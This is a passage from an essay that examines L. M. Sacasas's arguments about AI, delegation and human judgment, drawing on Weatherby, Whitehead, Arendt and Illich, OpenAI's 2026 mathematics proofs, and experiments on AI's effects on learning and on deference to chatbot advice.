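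Coeckelbergh and Gunkel discuss responsibility, which they understand as responding to others. They want companies to respond to people's needs and values when developing these systems, and they ask who decides which texts are permissible and whose labor goes into making them. These are good questions, and Sacasas barely touches on them. But Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also propose treating humans, language and technology as co-authors, which makes it harder to say who owes the tenant a repair. They mention an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people can deserve blame for text they generate even if their claim to credit is doubtful. That argument seems right for the landlord, and it keeps her responsible.

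Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University and the author of *Language Machines* (2025), offers a more direct challenge. Sacasas mentions the book but says he hasn't yet read it in earnest. Weatherby told Robin Manley in an interview that language is a system of signs whose meanings are determined by their relations to one another, and that reference and the speaker's intent are not its essence. He considers the output of language models real language because they capture a large part of that system, but he doesn't consider it evidence of intelligence.

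According to *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines* (2025), the claim makes communicative intent a "second order property" of language. Kirschenbaum swears early in the review and then asks whether readers were really just trying to grasp his intent. The joke works because a named scholar is swearing in an academic journal, so it also shows why readers care who is speaking.

Weatherby calls it "remainder humanism" when people concede that machines can do something but insist that humans do it better or more truly. People who argue this way have to retreat whenever the machines improve. Sacasas's remark about uncanny text has this weakness, because he suspects that generated text lacks qualities conveyed mainly by "the eloquence of the body." Letters written by people lack a body too, and Weatherby says that neither readers nor software can reliably tell generated text from human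 writing. If so, the uncanny feeling must come largely from knowing or suspecting that a machine wrote the text. Sacasas's point about responsibility is safer, since it doesn't depend on how the text reads.

### The kite and the airplane

In *Do Not Resign From Life*, Sacasas proposes that AI, as companies currently deploy it, tends to demoralize people. He acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal. Clay Shirky, a vice-provost at New York University, spent much of two years talking with professors and students about AI and noticed that they had begun to express sadness. Marc Watkins, who also works at a university, observed that even students who don't use AI can wonder whether their skills matter when they see the advertising and watch classmates do homework with it.

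Sacasas replies that people don't need to be the best at something, or the only creatures capable of it, to have a reason to do it. Machines fly faster and farther than the swallow-tailed kite, a bird of prey, but that is no reason for the kite to stop flying, since it was never trying to prove that it was unique. Similarly, he says, people should think, write and judge for themselves because it makes them happy, even if machines can do the same. This argument is close to Weatherby's objection to remainder humanism, and it makes Sacasas's position hard to refute by pointing to what a new model can do.

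One reader commented that the essay "feels oddly defeatist" and that people are irreplaceable because of their bodies and because their creativity and taste grow out of experience. That may be true, but anyone who bases human worth on these traits has to show that each new machine lacks them. Sacasas would still have a reason to write even if machines matched people on every one.

Sacasas seems to use "happiness" in a sense close to Aristotle's, in which people live well by exercising their human capacities. If he meant only enjoyment, people who hate writing would have no reason to do it. He concedes in a footnote that his view requires an account of what human beings are and which capacities matter, but he doesn't give one there. He needs one because few people feel diminished by letting a machine do long division or remember phone numbers.

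The example of the kite also leaves out being useful to others. A kite catches its food by flying, and airplanes don't compete for that food. People use their skills to earn a living and help others, and part of the sadness that Shirky and Watkins describe probably comes from the prospect of no longer being needed. Sacasas says he mostly leaves economics out of the essay, but people are also needed outside paid work. Illich wanted people to be competent so that they could help their neighbors, and a neighbor with a good enough chatbot may not want the help. Although hardly anyone ever needed people to play chess, it supports Sacasas that they still play decades after a computer beat the world champion.

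### After the proofs of October 2026

Mathematicians have since had to face this. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that by OpenAI's own count these solve 63 percent of the problems completely. They add that 42 percent come with a full certificate from the proof-checking program Lean. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal" (quoted in The Straits Times, *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). Later that month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture about how little space is needed to turn a needle.

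Sacasas's 2023 remark that nothing like understanding occurs in a language model is now hard to defend, unless understanding requires consciousness. Weatherby's claim that these systems capture language but not intelligence is also hard to defend. The charge that chatbots are indifferent to truth looks weaker in mathematics, where developers can reward a model for answers that a computer has checked. Developers have no such check for what a chatbot tells a lonely person about her life. That part of Sacasas's warning doesn't depend on the models being unintelligent, since a more capable model may well be more persuasive.

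Ownership matters less for a proof than for a promise, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it, but ownership still matters somewhat. OpenAI's October 6 papers name no authors, and Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that leaving them out implies mathematics is no longer a human endeavor. Someone also has to explain the results. OpenAI described its later manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

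Sacasas's claim about demoralization has gained the most support. Nicholas Williams wrote in the same collection that solving problems no longer seemed to distinguish mathematicians, and that this was sad for those who like solving them. Sacasas would tell him to keep solving them. But a problem is no longer open once someone publishes a proof, whereas people can still fly kites now that airplanes exist. Wilton made the related point that open problems are a resource mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that these problems give their work structure and long-term goals.

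Sacasas's reply works better for understanding than for discovery, since students have always spent years learning proofs that other people found. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) also wants to keep human understanding at the center, partly because mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do further things with them. He notes that this won't persuade anyone who is happy to have AI do the understanding and applying as well. Sacasas's reason would still hold in that case, because people can enjoy understanding a theorem that a machine understands better. Still, it takes years to become good enough at mathematics to contribute anything, and Henry Bradford worried in the Proofs and Prompts collection that bright young people may no longer have the incentives to make that effort. Sacasas gives them a reason to want to, but they would still need a way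 to earn a living while they learn.

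## What can be delegated: judgment, learning and responsibility

Sacasas doesn't want people to do everything themselves, so he needs a way to say what they should keep doing. He tries to give one in *Life Cannot Be Delegated* (2024), a short year-end essay about a sentence by the historian Lewis Mumford. In 1964 Mumford described modern technology as a "magnificent bribe." It offers people food, transport, medicine and entertainment in quantities that only a few had before, provided they take whatever the system offers and ask for nothing else. Mumford answered that "life cannot be delegated."

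Sacasas takes "life" here to mean a full and whole life, which requires a person's complete involvement. On that definition the sentence is true, but people can't use it to decide what to keep doing themselves. More usefully, he advises people to be especially careful about delegating the ways they express care, develop skill, relate to one another, make moral judgments and take responsibility.

He adds that ordinary chores can do all of this. He quotes the poet Gary Snyder, who thought herding children into the car pool was as hard as chanting sutras on a cold morning, and just as good a discipline. Snyder also mentions washing dishes, but few families would become closer by giving up their dishwasher. If almost any chore can express care, we can't use the list to decide which chores to keep.

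Sacasas therefore turns to Illich's thresholds and asks how much people can delegate before what remains is no longer a full life. Suppose a man lets his phone remind him of a friend's birthday. A few years later he has a chatbot draft the greeting, and eventually an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, sends one every year without telling him. By then the man has nothing to do with the message his friend receives. Most people would agree that he went too far at some point but disagree about when. Sacasas expects this disagreement, saying that thresholds vary from person to person, that finding them takes practical wisdom, and that the wish for a universal rule is probably a symptom of the problem. This is sensible, but it assumes that people who delegate a lot can still tell when they have delegated too much.

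### Whitehead, Arendt and the athlete

People who favor delegation often quote the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilization advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and should come only at decisive moments. In *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious*, Sacasas points out that Whitehead was discussing mathematical notation. Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper follows a routine without thinking about why it works, so she can think about the problem she is trying to solve. But she had to learn the routine, and she decides when to use it.

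Sacasas thinks sport makes Whitehead's point better than mathematics does. Young athletes repeat dull drills until they no longer have to think about the movements, and only then can they play creatively. Because this automation happens inside the athlete, someone who had a machine do the drills to get to the exciting parts sooner would never learn to play creatively.

This is a good argument about drills, but not every tedious task is a drill. A tennis champion can pay someone to string her rackets without playing any worse. The difference is whether doing the task builds an ability the person will need. A law student who has a chatbot summarize her cases is skipping drills, while a lawyer with thirty years' experience may only be handing off a chore. Even the lawyer should be careful, because abilities fade without practice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*,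 cite endoscopy research suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can become worse at diagnosis without it.

Whitehead's remark also bothers Sacasas because Hannah Arendt asked for the opposite. In *The Human Condition* (1958), with Sputnik and automation in mind, she proposed that people "think what we are doing." She feared that technology would let people do things they could no longer discuss in ordinary language, until they needed machines to think and speak for them. Arendt saw this as a political danger because people who can't talk about what they are doing can't govern themselves.

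Sacasas suspects that Whitehead's principle reverses at some point, after which a society gets worse as it does more without thinking. He argues that when people and institutions hand tasks to AI agents, they create a layer of activity that lacks active human judgment and oversight, and people consciously do a smaller share of what happens in the world. He compares this layer to the unconscious, which drives people to act in ways they don't understand. More speculatively, he calls the chatbot an "anti-therapist" that soothes people and leads them away from self-knowledge.

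Sacasas acknowledges that people have lived with opaque systems since at least the industrial age. He thinks AI differs because it is closer to ordinary life and because people set it going themselves. That seems to be a difference of degree. Even before chatbots, few people who were refused a bank loan could say exactly why. An AI agent could even be easier to oversee than a bureaucracy if it keeps a record of every step, but delegation saves time only if people leave most of that record unread.

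A reader who had studied with the philosopher Albert Borgmann suggested in a comment how Whitehead and Arendt could both be right. People can't deliberate all day, so they should use their reflective moments to decide what a good life looks like and then arrange their surroundings to encourage it. Borgmann called this the Churchill Principle, after Winston Churchill's remark that "we shape our buildings, and thereafter they shape us." For example, a family that has thought about phones and agreed to keep them out of the bedrooms can follow the rule every night without deciding again. The reader worries that technology companies now arrange much of our surroundings without asking anyone.

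### Is careful use any protection?

In *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (June 2026), Sacasas argues that AI is an environment that changes how people perceive and choose, whatever they use it for. He writes that care and intentionality are "beside the point," and that people who trust their own vigilance are probably worse off for it.

The idea comes mostly from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and from Illich's late work. McLuhan held that a medium alters people's patterns of perception regardless of its content, which he compared to the meat a burglar brings to distract the watchdog. Television changed how families spent their evenings whether they watched opera or wrestling. Illich came to think his earlier work was inadequate because, around the mid-twentieth century, the age of tools had given way to an age of systems that nobody can stand outside. He wanted to study how tools affect perception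 instead of what people can do with them. If he was right, the standard of conviviality that Sacasas took from him also needs revision, though Sacasas still recommends the book.

Sacasas offers little evidence about AI itself and admits it is anecdotal. A reader at a company of 600,000 people told him the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. A computer scientist told him he could feel his own judgment shifting and could see the harm to junior colleagues. Sacasas also points to nearly twenty years of smartphones and social media, which he believes have misshaped even the most vigilant users.

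The writer Steven Johnson advises the opposite. Instead of cognitive offloading, he recommends "cognitive uploading", which means using AI as a researcher, tutor and editor. Because chatbots flatter people, he also tells them to ask for counterarguments. Sacasas relies on a reply by Charley Johnson, who argues that people can turn down every suggestion and still end up somewhere they wouldn't have gone alone. Asking for a counterargument doesn't solve this, he says, because the counterargument is also fluent and ready-made, and people can surrender their judgment to it just as easily.

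The experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which a writing assistant shifted people's opinions even after a warning, supports Charley Johnson's argument. But human tutors and editors also lead people to ideas they wouldn't have reached alone, which is usually why people want their help, so Johnson needs to show that AI's influence is worse. It might be worse, for example, because a few companies' models advise hundreds of millions of people and could push them all in the same direction, whereas human editors push their writers in many different ones.

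The 2026 essay is hard to reconcile with *Life Cannot Be Delegated*, which asked people to use practical wisdom to find their own thresholds. If AI changes the perception they need to find a threshold, they may cross it without noticing. Arguing that AI became an environment only after 2024 would not resolve the conflict, because Sacasas makes the same claim about electronic and digital media in general, which were already everywhere when he wrote the earlier essay.

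His remedy raises a similar difficulty. Following Illich, he proposes recovering the senses through an ascetic training of perception, which Illich thought friendship depended on. Suppose a woman takes long walks without her phone and memorizes poems, and as a result she notices when a chatbot's answer is glib and uses AI more carefully. If the training helps her, then how carefully people use AI does matter. Otherwise, the training can hardly be the best response to AI that Sacasas takes it to be. His bird app adds to the difficulty, because it is software that trained his perception.

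It is easier to defend the more modest claim that constant vigilance is exhausting and people do better with habits and arrangements they have settled in advance. Sacasas likes Pascal's criticism of the Stoics, who thought that people can always do what they can sometimes do. Someone who wants to drink less will probably succeed more often by keeping no wine in the house than by resolving every evening to stop at one glass. The Churchill Principle recommends this kind of arrangement, which is also a way of being careful.

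### Risk scores and graduation requirements

Sacasas had already used Pascal's line in "Outsourcing Virtue," a 2021 newsletter essay that The Point later published in expanded form. He begins with T. S. Eliot's description of people who dream of "systems so perfect that no one will need to be good." Bureaucracies pursue this dream by replacing judgment with rules. Social media has the opposite defect, because people need extraordinary self-control to use it without harm. The technology writer Evgeny Morozov bought a safe with a timer to lock up his phone, but he could unscrew the timer, so he had to lock up the screwdriver too. When people fall short of the virtue a system requires, they call for more rules. Sacasas blames the desire to operate at ever larger scales.

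One of his examples is NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. *Wired* reported in 2021 on a 32-year-old woman with endometriosis who lost her pain medication, without explanation, because the software had given her a high score. The company insists that a score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But most states require doctors to consult the monitoring programs that its software runs, and doctors who don't can lose their licenses. In theory the doctor still decides, but she has strong reasons to follow the score, and she can blame the algorithm if the patient suffers.

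Sacasas accepts codes and systems as long as people apply them with judgment. He says less about how judgment goes wrong without them. Doctors using their own discretion helped cause the opioid epidemic, and a score might restrain careless doctors. It would do less harm if doctors could overrule it by giving their reasons. Still, the case supports his later claim that individual care offers little protection, because even a conscientious doctor faces the same pressure.

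In *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, Sacasas discusses Ohio State, which was requiring the use of AI under its AI Fluency initiative, and Purdue, which was making "AI competency" a condition of graduation. He notes that such institutions stand to receive substantial funding from technology companies. He also finds it curious that people who call AI inevitable work so hard to impose it. Once AI is everywhere, adopting it looks like something nobody chose. Joseph Weizenbaum, the inventor of ELIZA, called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because people who believe it need not feel responsible for anything. Weizenbaum thought resisting it took a modest, everyday courage, mostly in the face of petty career worries.

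A university can require students to learn about AI without requiring them to delegate their thinking to it, and a good course would include practice in working without it. The pressure to adopt AI comes from incentives as well as rhetoric. Sacasas mentions the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone acts in their own interest and everyone ends up worse off. A student who writes her own essays while her classmates use chatbots may get lower grades, and her courage doesn't help them. Situations like this usually require a rule that binds everyone, but Sacasas recommends courage and doesn't propose such a rule.

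### Experiments on learning

If careful use is beside the point, it shouldn't much matter how companies design a chatbot or how people use it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of design with nearly a thousand high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which PNAS published in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large school in Turkey in fall 2023, in about fifty classrooms from ninth to eleventh grade. The students had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics.

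One group of students practiced with only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of full answers. During practice, the GPT Base group's grades were 48 percent higher than those of the group without AI, and the GPT Tutor group's were 127 percent higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the group that had practiced without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as that group.

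The GPT Base students resemble the athlete whose machine does the drills, and the researchers found that these students had used the chatbot as a crutch. But GPT Tutor used the same underlying model and mostly avoided the harm, so design matters a good deal. Sacasas could reply that even the tutor left students no better at mathematics than a textbook did, though their practice grades were more than twice as high. GPT-4 is an old model by now, and current ones may teach better, but they are also better at doing students' work for them.

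Later research has reached a similar conclusion. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on math problems and the knowledge they gained from them. The decline varied with the students' age and with supervision, which suggests that the conditions of use matter. The paper argues that calculators and search engines saved effort without the same loss of knowledge because they left the reasoning to the student.

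AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review from Stanford, is broader. By the end of June, Walker, Fesler and colleagues had collected 1,686 papers, but only 52 used methods strong enough to show cause and effect, up from 20 in the March edition. In that earlier edition, Fesler, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that students did better while they had AI, but results were mixed once they lost it. Tools with teaching safeguards looked more promising than general chatbots. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports on the November edition, which found that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Only five of the newly added studies of students took place in American schools, so American teachers have reason to be cautious about relying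 on the results.

More favorable summaries of the research on AI in education deserve less trust. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier research. All 39 were favorable, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

### Experiments on judgment

In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave studied how well people resist bad advice on puzzles that tempt them into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender", as opposed to offloading a limited task, such as arithmetic, while staying in charge of the reasoning.

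Participants solving puzzles could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Without telling them, Shaw and Nave had it randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, those who had consulted it followed its answer about 80 percent of the time. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

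The third experiment tested whether people could do better if they had reason to be careful. Some participants earned twenty cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent among participants without pay or feedback. The table shows how many puzzles people solved in the first and third experiments.

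| | No chatbot | Chatbot gives right answers | Chatbot gives wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Care clearly made a difference, since people with pay and feedback rejected bad advice twice as often. But they had also become much better at solving puzzles alone, and with a faulty chatbot they gave over a quarter fewer correct answers than they otherwise would have. The proportional drop was about the same for the other participants. This suggests that attention matters but isn't enough.

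The experiments also count against the claim that AI harms the diligent most. People who enjoy effortful thinking and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to accept wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept them.

"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this behavior. Shaw and Nave apply it to anyone who consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer, including people who read its explanation and found it convincing. They acknowledge that deferring to a system that is usually right can be reasonable. Accepting a good chatbot's answer to a puzzle is much like trusting a calculator, although it won't make anyone better at puzzles.

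These studies compare people who have a chatbot for an hour or a few weeks with people who don't. Both groups live in the same society, so if AI has changed how everyone perceives things, as Sacasas believes, the comparison won't reveal it. Researchers might learn more by following schools or workplaces that adopt AI at different times and checking, years later, how well people there judge for themselves.
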